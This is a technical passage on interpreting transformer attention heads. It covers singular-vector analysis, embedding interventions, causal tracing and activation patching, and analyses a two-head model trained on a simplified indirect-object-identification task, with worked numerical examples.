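All these interpretations assume that singular vectors correspond to features the model uses. But singular vectors must be perpendicular, and features need not be. Suppose a head should attend when the query contains feature $a$ and the key contains $c$, or when the query contains $b$ and the key contains $d$. Let

$$a=(1,0),\qquad b=(0.8,\,0.6),\qquad W_{QK}=ac^{\top}+bd^{\top}$$

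with $c$ and $d$ perpendicular and of length 1. The query-side singular vectors point along $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the key-side ones along $c+d$ and $c-d$. None of them is a feature. The first pair of vectors supplies 0.9 of the score of 1 for both combinations, so a trace would report one signal where the model uses two pairs of features.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the two do match. They prove that if a head learns to respond to a single feature pair, its QK matrix has rank one and its query-side singular vector is proportional to

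$$(XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the wanted query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur there. If the features spread equally in all directions, $XX^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector matches $x_1$ exactly. If $a$ and $b$ are the only features and the head should respond to $a$ alone, the formula gives (0.6, −0.8). This vector is perpendicular to $b$, so the head ignores $b$, but its cosine similarity with $a$ is only 0.6.

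They then trained a small model that learned its features and one attention head together. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to recognise, all the relevant features aligned with singular vectors. The features moved during training and became nearly perpendicular, which reduced interference. A real model has many heads reading the same stream, so its features may not be able to suit all of them in this way.

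The match is weaker when the features are unevenly spread. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella estimated this unevenness in GPT-2 and reproduced it in the small model with fixed features. Even when the unevenness was close to the highest they found in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of up to 41 degrees. Correcting for the covariance of the features, an approach based on the theorem, improved the match significantly. When there were more features to recognise than the head had dimensions, some features shared a pair of singular vectors, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

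In real models the features are unknown, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of a head's relative attention, as they should if singular vectors align with features. For IOI heads in Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough by the end of training. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. A few dominant singular values cannot explain the concentration, because the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

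The rotation test shows that the model's activations line up with particular singular vectors, but not that each vector represents one feature. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the score is just as concentrated even though the main direction blends two features. To separate such features, researchers would need inputs that contain one without the other.

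## Changing the input embeddings to test what a head depends on

Ordinary text rarely contains one feature without the others that usually accompany it. Every name stands at some position, for example, so a head that attends to the first name in a sentence may be responding to the name or to the position. An embedding intervention, which changes only the input vectors, can separate the two. The test has four steps:

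1. State a claim that the result could refute, such as "this head finds names by their position, whichever names they are".
2. Choose an input change that removes only the information in question. Here, one can give every name the same vector, the average over all names.
3. Run the model on the original input and on the changed one.
4. Compare the head's attention pattern, its output and the model's answer between the two runs.

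All three measurements are necessary because they can give conflicting results. If the claim in step 1 is true and the head copies what it reads, its attention pattern stays the same, but it now copies the same blend of names from every sentence, so the model can no longer pick the right name. Someone who looked only at the model's answer would conclude that the head finds names by their identity, when only its output depends on identity.

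### Four terms in an attention score

The earlier rotation example for previous-token attention used only the last of the four terms in a first-layer attention score. An embedding intervention can affect all four. With token vectors $e$ and position vectors $p$, they are:

$$s_{ij}=\underbrace{e_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_j}_{\text{token–token}}+\underbrace{e_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j}_{\text{token–position}}+\underbrace{p_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_j}_{\text{position–token}}+\underbrace{p_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

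The first word in each label refers to the query side and the second to the key side. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a language model with separate vectors for content and position, uses the same expansion. It argues that earlier methods wrongly left out the position–token term.

Suppose a head reads at the third token of "John Mary John" and attends only to the first two positions. Identical names score 4 with each other and different names score 0. A "John" on the query side also adds 2 to the score of position 1, while a "Mary" would add nothing. Position 3 on the query side adds 1 to the score of any "Mary" and 3 to the score of position 2. The table gives the score of the first "John" minus the score of "Mary". In the middle column both names have the same averaged vector, so each number is the score of position 1 minus the score of position 2.

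| Term | Intact | Names averaged | Positions 1 and 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token–token | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Token–position | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Position–token | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Position–position | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Attention on "John" (position 1 if averaged) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Averaging eliminates the two terms that have a token vector on the key side, because both positions now hold the same token vector. The token–position term remains but is weaker, because the reading token is also a name and has been replaced by an average too. If the head read from a word such as "to", this term would keep its full value of 2.

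Swapping the position vectors reverses the sign of the two terms with a position on the key side and leaves the others unchanged, so comparing the intact and swapped runs separates the influence of the token from that of its position. Half the sum of the two runs' totals is 3, the preference for the token "John", and half the difference is −1, the preference for position 1.

The expansion is exact only in the first layer, because later heads read a stream in which earlier components have already mixed tokens and positions. Layer normalisation complicates even the first layer by dividing each sum $e_j+p_j$ by a number that depends on both parts. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) handles this in GPT-2 small by approximating each key as a token part plus a position part. For six first-layer heads, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention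 to the wrong positions.

Since softmax exponentiates the scores, Gibson's two parts multiply:

$$A_{nj}=\frac{k_j\,c_j}{\sum_l k_l\,c_l}$$

Here $k_j$ is the *positional kernel*, the attention the head would give to position $j$ if all tokens were identical, and $c_j$ depends on the token at that position. With kernel values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and token factors $c_j$ of 1, 1 and 5, the attention weights are 0.28, 0.17 and 0.56. Gibson found three kernel shapes among the first-layer heads. Some decay slowly and spread attention broadly, some concentrate it on nearby tokens, and some are almost uniform.

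### Four kinds of input change

Replacing each embedding in a class, such as names, with the class average removes the differences within the class but keeps what its members share, so the model can still detect that a name is present. The average is not the embedding of any real token, and it is usually shorter than the vectors that went into it (the average of six perpendicular unit vectors has a length of 0.41). Position vectors therefore have more influence than normal unless the average is rescaled. Averaging also makes every name match every other name, so a duplicate-token head would detect a repeat at every name after the first, even if no name repeats.

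Adding Gaussian noise (random numbers) to the chosen token vectors is the easiest change to make because it needs no matching second prompt. Its effect depends strongly on the amount. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than researchers commonly use, a model can still complete the prompt correctly. Models may also rebuild the information that the change removed, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores that information. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs. It tests whether certain heads are responsible by forcing groups of heads to attend equally to all available positions, so that they can't attend selectively.

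Replacing a token with another real one, such as "John" with "Mary", keeps the input within the range of normal text, but it tests only the properties that differ between the two tokens.

One can also swap two position vectors, set them to zero or shift the whole text to later positions. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that moderate shifts did not change GPT-2's top prediction on simple sentences such as "The capital of France is". But shifts can change attention a great deal. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues shifted all positions by 16, 64 or 256 in four pretrained models that add position vectors. The largest change in a first-layer attention score was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest score. In their tests, a shift of 256 positions lowered such models' accuracy by up to 52 percentage points.

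Training a new model without position vectors is a different experiment from changing the embeddings of an existing one. When Adhikari retrained the two-head IOI model this way, it reached about 70% accuracy and both heads attended mainly to the correct name, whereas the original model's heads have distinct attention patterns. Retraining therefore shows how well a model can do the task without position vectors, but not what the original heads depend on, because the new model has learned different heads.

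### Restoring one component at a time

Changing the input alone rarely identifies the head responsible for a behaviour. Every component that reads the changed vectors may respond, and so may every later component that reads their outputs. If a head in layer 9 attends differently after a name changes, it may be responding to the name itself or to the outputs of earlier heads that responded to the name.

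Activation patching narrows this down. One takes a head's output from the run on the original (clean) input and restores it in the run on the changed (corrupted) input. The share of the behaviour that returns is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{restored}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. If it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 with the head restored, the effect is $3/6$, or 0.5.

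Restoration shows that a head's output carries information the answer depends on and the input change removed. It doesn't show whether the head read this information directly from the input. To test that, one can use the changed vectors only to compute this head's queries, keys or values, and give every other component the original ones.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this procedure, which they named *causal tracing*, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored the clean activation at one layer and token position, let the rest of the model run, and recorded how much the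 probability of "Seattle" rose.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject and that later heads copy the result to the last token.

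A further test supports the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a state in the residual stream while holding all MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had acted through the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not remove the effect.

The location is less precise than it looks from these numbers, because tracing of MLP layers usually restores several adjacent layers at once. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found only a weak peak when they restored single layers. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The result therefore describes a band of layers acting together.

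### Is the located site the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues also used the traced site to choose where to edit the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better in layers where tracing finds the fact.

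One study traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

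Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, for example by erasing or strengthening a fact. The closest match was training the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, the same input that tracing uses. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add, so many layers could hold a fact even if only some do. If so, tracing and editing test different things, and tracing's failure to predict which edits work doesn't refute the location it finds. But a successful edit is poor evidence for that location, because an edit elsewhere might have worked equally well. Similarly, the head that carries a piece of information need not be the best place to change the behaviour.

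### Noise against token replacement

The kind of corruption can also change which components look important. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual experiment with replacement subjects, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL disappeared. With noise, the peak was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

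They made the same comparison for the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In 500 sentences, they either added noise to the second mention of the subject (S2) or replaced it with the other name, which switched the correct answer. They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table gives the detections when they measured the probability of the correct name.

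| Heads in the known circuit | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from using probability as the measure. After token replacement, the original correct name has a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03, which is too little to stand out. The logit difference has no such floor, and when it was used instead, both methods detected equal numbers of heads in every class except the duplicate-token heads.

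Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also contributes to the disagreement by disrupting the model's normal operation, and they offer three pieces of tentative evidence. The first concerns L0H10, a duplicate-token head that normally attends from S2 to the first mention of the subject and helps the model answer. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared and the head appeared to harm the answer. L0H10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noised vectors directly.

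On clean sentences, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After token replacement, they attended just as strongly to the name that had become correct. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

Restoring the inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, so clean inhibition signals cannot correct those heads. They recommend token replacement, with noise as a fallback for prompts that have no suitable counterpart.

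The choice of which token to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, they missed most of the name movers, whichever kind of corruption they used. When they changed the first two names in the sentence, almost every method found all three. The name movers copy those names, and changing S2 alters which one is correct without changing the names themselves. A head can therefore appear irrelevant because the experiment never changed the information it carries.

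### Restoring a head and removing it can give different rankings

One can also run the comparison in reverse by keeping the clean input and inserting one head's corrupted output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how the two results differ. Let $Y(x,h)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on input $x$ but the head's output comes from input $h$, with $c$ for clean and $k$ for corrupted. Then

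$$\text{restoring}=Y(k,c)-Y(k,k),\qquad \text{removing}=Y(c,c)-Y(c,k)$$

and removing minus restoring is the *interaction*, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose a behaviour needs two heads and the logit difference is 4 only if both have their clean outputs, and 0 otherwise. Removing either head then has an effect of 4, restoring either has an effect of 0, and the interaction is 4.

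Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is limited by how far the input change moves the head's output and how far it moves everything that bypasses the head. The two measures should therefore agree when the input change is small. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them over all heads was 0.92 when the IOI prompts differed only by a swap of names. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

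The heads most affected are those that work only in combination. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring duplicate-token and previous-token heads alone had almost no effect, because their signals matter only if other heads are also in their clean state. This may be one reason why Zhang and Nanda, who restored single heads, found so few of the duplicate-token heads. Conversely, removing a backup name mover has little effect because a negative interaction hides its contribution, which restoring the head can reveal.

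Even using both directions leaves a question open: would a head have the same effect if an earlier head had changed? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why changing one head at a time cannot generally answer it. Suppose head A feeds head B, so that B's output is normally $b=2a$, and A's clean output is $a=1$. Patching A lets B recompute, so $b=2a$ still holds. Patching B leaves $a=1$. Now add to the true formula for the logit difference the term

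$$(a-1)(b-2a)$$

This term is zero in both experiments, so the two formulas fit all the measurements equally well. Their predictions differ when both heads vary independently.

The remedy is to measure B's effect twice, once with A clean and once with A changed. Kadu and colleagues did this for an inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. Changing the inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, and repeating the test on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. So once this name mover's output is fixed, it contributes nearly the same amount whatever the inhibition head writes. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

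### Activations outside their normal range

Zhang and Nanda's worry about noise applies to many other interventions. Even if both prompts are ordinary text, a patched run combines one head's output from the first with everything else from the second, and this combination may never occur naturally. For example, suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

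In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such departures in all three of the common methods they measured. They consider a departure harmless if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore, but it can mislead if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention.

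Their example has two classes of input, A and B, and a unit that adds the first two entries of its input, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. On every natural input of either class the unit is silent. A researcher tries to turn the class-B input $(0,0,1,0)$ into class A by adding the difference between the class averages:

$$(0,0,1,0)+(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)=(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$$

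The unit's result is now $0.5+0.5-1+0.5=0.5$, and this alone switches the decision to A. The intervention produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network never uses for class A.

One safeguard is to measure how far an activation lies from those in normal runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations beyond a set distance and treats those with a large effect as suspect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. No prompt in their benchmark activated a pathway, so the models' normal behaviour stayed the same. They could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions had succeeded only because of a planted pathway.

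Distance from normal activations did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. A score of 0.5 means that a measure ranks wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones no more often than chance. On a pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine ones did. The distance that *reward-lens* uses, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies, was inconsistent across models and tasks.

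Liu and Chen had more success when they looked at later layers. They held each later neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within range and only their combination was abnormal.

Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models, which partly answers the objection. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B for directions that change the answer, excluding those the model is known to use. About 30% of its successes on one task looked suspect. The low figures don't rule out abnormal combinations, because the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted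 pathways of that kind. Liu and Chen patched activations inside the model and did not test adding noise to the input embeddings, so their result is not evidence that causal tracing avoids the problem.

Noise may be a special case because the model can detect it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports such detection for noise in the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Later components may therefore respond to the noise itself as well as to the loss of information.

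### Choosing a better replacement value

A second reply is to choose replacements that mislead later components less. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term *spoofing* for cases where a replacement supplies false information instead of only removing true information. Its method replaces a component's output with the constant that damages the model's performance least. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.5 and the best constant raises it by 0.2, the extra 0.3 under zero ablation comes from spoofing. Some of the 0.2 may too, because even the best constant can convey weak information. One could choose a common vector for all names this way instead of taking their average.

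How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in accuracy when selected units were ablated each way. The drops correlated at 0.99 or higher in most models, but at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the units' average activations are almost zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. A ranking can still be robust to the choice of ablation in GPT-2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup heads in the IOI circuit, and the method's results stayed stable under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement.

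Grant and colleagues tried to keep interventions close to normal activations. When training a map to find which directions encode a variable, they add a penalty on the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced departures from natural activations without lowering the intervention's success rate. They note that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

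### What remains to change in rotary models

Rotary models add no position vector to the residual stream, so researchers cannot swap or average one. They can still change token vectors in the same way as before. If all tokens are given the same vector, all first-layer queries are identical before rotation, and so are all keys. Any remaining preference for one position over another therefore comes from distance.

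A position test has to change some distances between tokens and not others, because position affects a head's scores only through those distances. Zhang and colleagues found that shifting the whole text changed attention scores in four rotary models by no more than rounding error. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) changes only some distances in a study of compressed attention, by moving the last 256 queries of a text to later positions while the keys stay in place. This increases every distance between a moved query and a key by the same amount without changing the content of either. The test showed that one version's errors came from distances absent from its training.

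Each rotary head rotates its own queries and keys, so researchers can alter the distances for one head alone. A changed position vector, by contrast, enters the residual stream and reaches every component. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) found that small rotary models relied on a single first-layer head for almost all positional reasoning on one task. Setting that head's output to zero caused accuracy to collapse, but this removes everything the head writes. Changing only its distances would test its use of position more directly.

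But changing the rotation doesn't remove all information about position. A head that attends equally to every available token gives the first token a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3. If the first token is distinctive, the head's output indicates how far into the text each position is, and later heads can read this from the residual stream like any other content.

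## All three tools on a two-head model trained for one task

Adhikari applied all three tools to the same small models in a study first posted in October 2025 and later revised. The models learned only a simplified version of indirect object identification. They are small enough that one can build a solution by hand and work out what each tool would show for it.

### Sixty sequences of three names

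Each input has five tokens: a start marker, three names and an end marker. The first two names differ, and the third repeats one of them. At the end marker, the model must predict the name that appears only once. The answer is "John" for "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" for "John Mary John". Six names give 30 ordered pairs for the first two positions, and either name can repeat, so there are 60 sequences.

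The models have no MLP layers and no layer normalisation. The residual stream has 8 dimensions, and the vocabulary has 8 tokens (six names and two markers). The model adds a position vector to each token's embedding. The heads in a layer split the 8 dimensions equally, so a single head has size 8 and each of two heads has size 4. Both layouts have the same number of weights. Adhikari put all 60 sequences in every training batch and measured the loss only at the end marker.

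| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| No attention layer | Each name has a probability of about 17% |
| One layer, one head | Each name in the sequence has a probability of about 50% |
| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position vectors | About 70% accuracy |
| Two layers, one head each | Similar to the one-layer model with two heads |

In the one-head model, the end marker attends about equally to the first two names. The OV matrix raises the logit of whichever name the head attends to and slightly lowers the logits of the others, so those two names end up with similar logits. Adhikari concludes that a single head cannot both find the right name and copy it to the output.

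### When one head must fail

A short argument supports this conclusion under two assumptions. The first is that the end marker attends to the three names with weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ that depend only on position. The second is that attending to a name with weight 1 adds $c$ to that name's logit and doesn't affect the other names' logits.

In "John Mary Mary", the logit of "John" is $c\,a_1$ and that of "Mary" is $c(a_2+a_3)$. In "John Mary John", they are $c(a_1+a_3)$ and $c\,a_2$. For a copying head, with $c>0$, the right answers require

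$$a_1>a_2+a_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_2>a_1+a_3$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0>2a_3$, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative. The head comes closest to satisfying both by ignoring the third name and attending equally to the first two. Both names then have the same logit, which is roughly what the trained one-head model does.

A suppressing head, with $c<0$, can attend to the third name and push the repeated name's logit below that of the right name. But the right name's logit is then at most 0, so at best it ties with the four names absent from the sequence, whose logits are also 0.

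A more flexible OV matrix doesn't help, even if attending to one name can change every other name's logit by any amount. Let $D$ be the average effect of a name on its own logit and $O$ its average effect on another name's logit. Ranking the right name above the repeated one in every sequence requires $O>D$, but ranking it above every absent name requires $D>O$.

The other assumption matters more. If attention can depend on the names, one head can solve the task. Number the names 1 to 6, and let the end marker attend to each name in proportion to its number and to the start marker in proportion to 1. Let the values depend only on position. For the name with number $t$, positions 1 and 2 each add $2t$ to the logit, position 3 subtracts $2t$, and the start marker subtracts $t^2$. If the three names have numbers $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, then

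$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{2t\,(n_1+n_2-n_3)-t^2}{1+n_1+n_2+n_3}$$

The third name cancels its earlier mention, so $n_1+n_2-n_3$ is the number $m$ of the correct name. The numerator equals $m^2-(t-m)^2$, which is largest at $t=m$. For the sequence 5, 2, 2, the six numerators are 9, 16, 21, 24, 25 and 24, so the model predicts name 5. Multiplying all the values by a large enough constant makes the prediction as confident as desired.

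This construction fits into 8 dimensions and one head of size 8, so a single head can solve the task. The one-head model failed because training did not find such a solution. This may be because the solution relies on a numerical order among the names that nothing in the task suggests.

### A two-head solution built by hand

With two heads, the task has a simple solution that treats all names alike. The first head attends equally to positions 1 and 2 and adds 10 to the logit of each name there. The second head attends only to position 3 and subtracts 10 from the logit of the name there, which is always the repeated one.

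| Head | Right name | Repeated name | Absent names | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns give the right name's logit plus and minus the repeated name's logit.

Heads of size 4 can't give six names six independent directions, but the solution still works. The names can be placed on a circle, 60 degrees apart, with each head writing a multiple of the attended name's direction. The repeated name still cancels exactly. The right name then has a logit of 10 and its two neighbours have logits of 5, so its probability is about 99%. Two dimensions are enough for the names, two for the positions and one to mark the last token.

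Neither head can do the task alone. Without the second head, the two names in the sequence tie, and without the first, the right name ties with the four absent ones. However, if we measure each head's contribution by logit difference, the second head gets all the credit because the first contributes zero.

### Sum and difference in the trained heads

Adhikari split the residual stream at the end marker into its components and projected each one onto four directions: the correct name, the repeated name, their sum and their difference. The first head's output aligned most closely with the sum and the second's with the difference, so Adhikari calls the first head additive and the second contrastive. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the repeated name and amplifies the correct one.

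Decomposition is unusually reliable in this model because each head's direct effect on the logits is also its total effect. Only the unembedding comes after the heads, so no later component can erase a head's output or compensate for its removal, and there is no normalisation to rescale what remains.

But the labels "additive" and "contrastive" depend on the choice of directions. The second head of the hand-built solution only suppresses one name, so its sum and difference components are equally large, at −10 and 10. If it also added 5 to every token's logit, it would give the right name 5 and the repeated name −5. Its sum would then be zero and it would look purely contrastive, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

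The four directions also overlap. If the two names have perpendicular directions of equal length, a vector exactly along their difference has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the right name's direction. Adhikari notes as a qualification that the second head's output also has a component along the right name, but even a perfectly contrastive head would have one. Such a head would have no component along the sum, because the sum and difference are perpendicular here, so overlap doesn't explain the second head's component along the sum. That component could come partly from a constant added to all logits.

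### The eigenvalues of the two heads

For the spectral analysis, Adhikari computed the eigenvalues of each head's QK matrix, which maps tokens to attention scores, and OV matrix, which maps tokens to logits. With a head size of 4, each matrix has at most four nonzero eigenvalues.

| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Main QK eigenvalues | −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i | −17.5, with smaller complex ones |
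| Score of the QK matrix | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| OV eigenvalues | Positive, without rotation | Half real and positive, half complex with negative real parts |

The score uses the same formula as the copying score. The first head's three listed QK eigenvalues sum to −0.6 and their magnitudes sum to 10.8. The ratio of these sums is already −0.06, so the head's fourth eigenvalue must be close to zero.

Adhikari interprets the first head's OV spectrum as a sign of copying, which is consistent with the head's alignment with the sum. The second head's spectrum suggests that it copies some combinations of names and reverses others while rotating them. A head that only suppressed names, like the second head in the hand-built solution, would have no positive OV eigenvalues. The trained head therefore does something more complicated, or at least encodes the suppression differently.

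Adhikari interprets the second head's large negative QK eigenvalue as strong suppression of attention to some tokens. This is the study's weakest inference, for two reasons.

The first is that the QK matrix has a row for every query token, but only the end marker's query affects the answer in a one-layer model. Take a vocabulary with just one name and the end marker, and let each row contain the scores that one query token gives to both tokens, the name first:

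$$M_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}\lambda & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $\lambda$ and 0. Changing $\lambda$ from −17.5 to 17.5 changes only how the name attends to itself, and the model never uses that attention. The end marker's scores, in the second row, stay the same.

Training could also produce one large real eigenvalue for a reason unrelated to suppression. The loss depends on the query matrix $W_Q$ only through the end marker's vector $x_{\text{end}}$, which is the same in all 60 sequences. The gradient for $W_Q$ at every training step is a column vector times $x_{\text{end}}^{\top}$, so it has rank one. If such updates dominate the trained weights, the QK matrix is also close to rank one and can have only one large eigenvalue, which must be real. Its sign would then depend on how the embeddings of the attended tokens relate to $x_{\text{end}}$. This argument is only approximate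 because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight separately.

The second problem is that the matrix leaves out positions. It contains only the token–token term of the attention score, but a head's attention can depend on the other three terms instead. In the hand-built solution, the position vectors alone determine where both heads attend, so all eigenvalues of both token-based QK matrices are zero even though the model always gives the right answer.

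There is also no random baseline. Adhikari notes that random matrices tend to have symmetric spectra and takes the asymmetry here as evidence of specialised roles. But the symmetry holds only on average, and a single matrix with four eigenvalues can easily depart from it. For a 4 by 4 matrix of independent normal entries, the score has a standard deviation of roughly a third, so the more extreme of the two QK scores, −0.65, is about two standard deviations from zero. The first head's OV spectrum is stronger evidence, because all four eigenvalues of such a random matrix are real in only one case in eight and all positive in fewer than one in sixteen.

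### Giving every name the same embedding

When Adhikari replaced the embedding of each of the six names with their average, the first head's average attention pattern looked the same, with the end marker attending to positions 1 and 2. Adhikari therefore calls the first head a positional head. The second head now attended mainly to position 3, where the repeated name appears.

The two heads of the hand-built solution use these same positions. The intervention therefore shows something that the token-based eigenvalues cannot, and it supports the view that one head collects the two candidate names while the other relies on the third.

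The evidence for the first head would be stronger with attention patterns for individual sequences. A head that strongly prefers "John" to "Mary" attends mostly to position 1 in some sequences and to position 2 in others. Its average pattern over both name orders can look as evenly divided as that of a head that ignores names. Comparing averages before and after the intervention can miss this difference, but the spread across sequences would reveal it.

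### Does the second head pick out the right name?

With the original embeddings, the second head behaves differently. According to Adhikari, it always attends to the third name (position 3) and to the right name, which is whichever of the first two (position 1 or 2) does not repeat. Adhikari concludes that this head is mainly responsible for finding the right name.

If this described individual sequences, the head would have to detect the repetition before choosing where to attend. A single attention layer can't do this from the end marker. Write $s_j$ for the score that the end marker gives to position $j$. The ratio of its attention to positions 1 and 2 is

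$$\frac{a_1}{a_2}=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_2}}=e^{s_1-s_2}$$

Each score depends only on the end marker and on the attended token and its position. Changing "John Mary Mary" to "John Mary John" therefore affects the attention on the first two names only through the softmax denominator, so both weights change by the same factor. If the head attends more to the first "John" than to the first "Mary" in "John Mary Mary", it must also do so in "John Mary John", where "Mary" is the right answer.

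The apparent switch comes from averaging over sequences. Suppose the softmax gives "John" nine times the weight of "Mary" and triples the weight of whichever name is at position 3. For simplicity, suppose the head ignores the markers.

| Sequence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Mary John John | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| *Average, first name right* | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
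| John Mary John | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| *Average, second name right* | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

In all four sequences, the ratio between the first two positions is 9 to 1 in favour of "John". Yet in the averages, the head appears to attend to the third name and the right name, switching between positions 1 and 2 as the right name moves. The right name gets more attention on average because a strongly preferred name receives most of the attention when it appears once, but that attention is split between two mentions when the name repeats.

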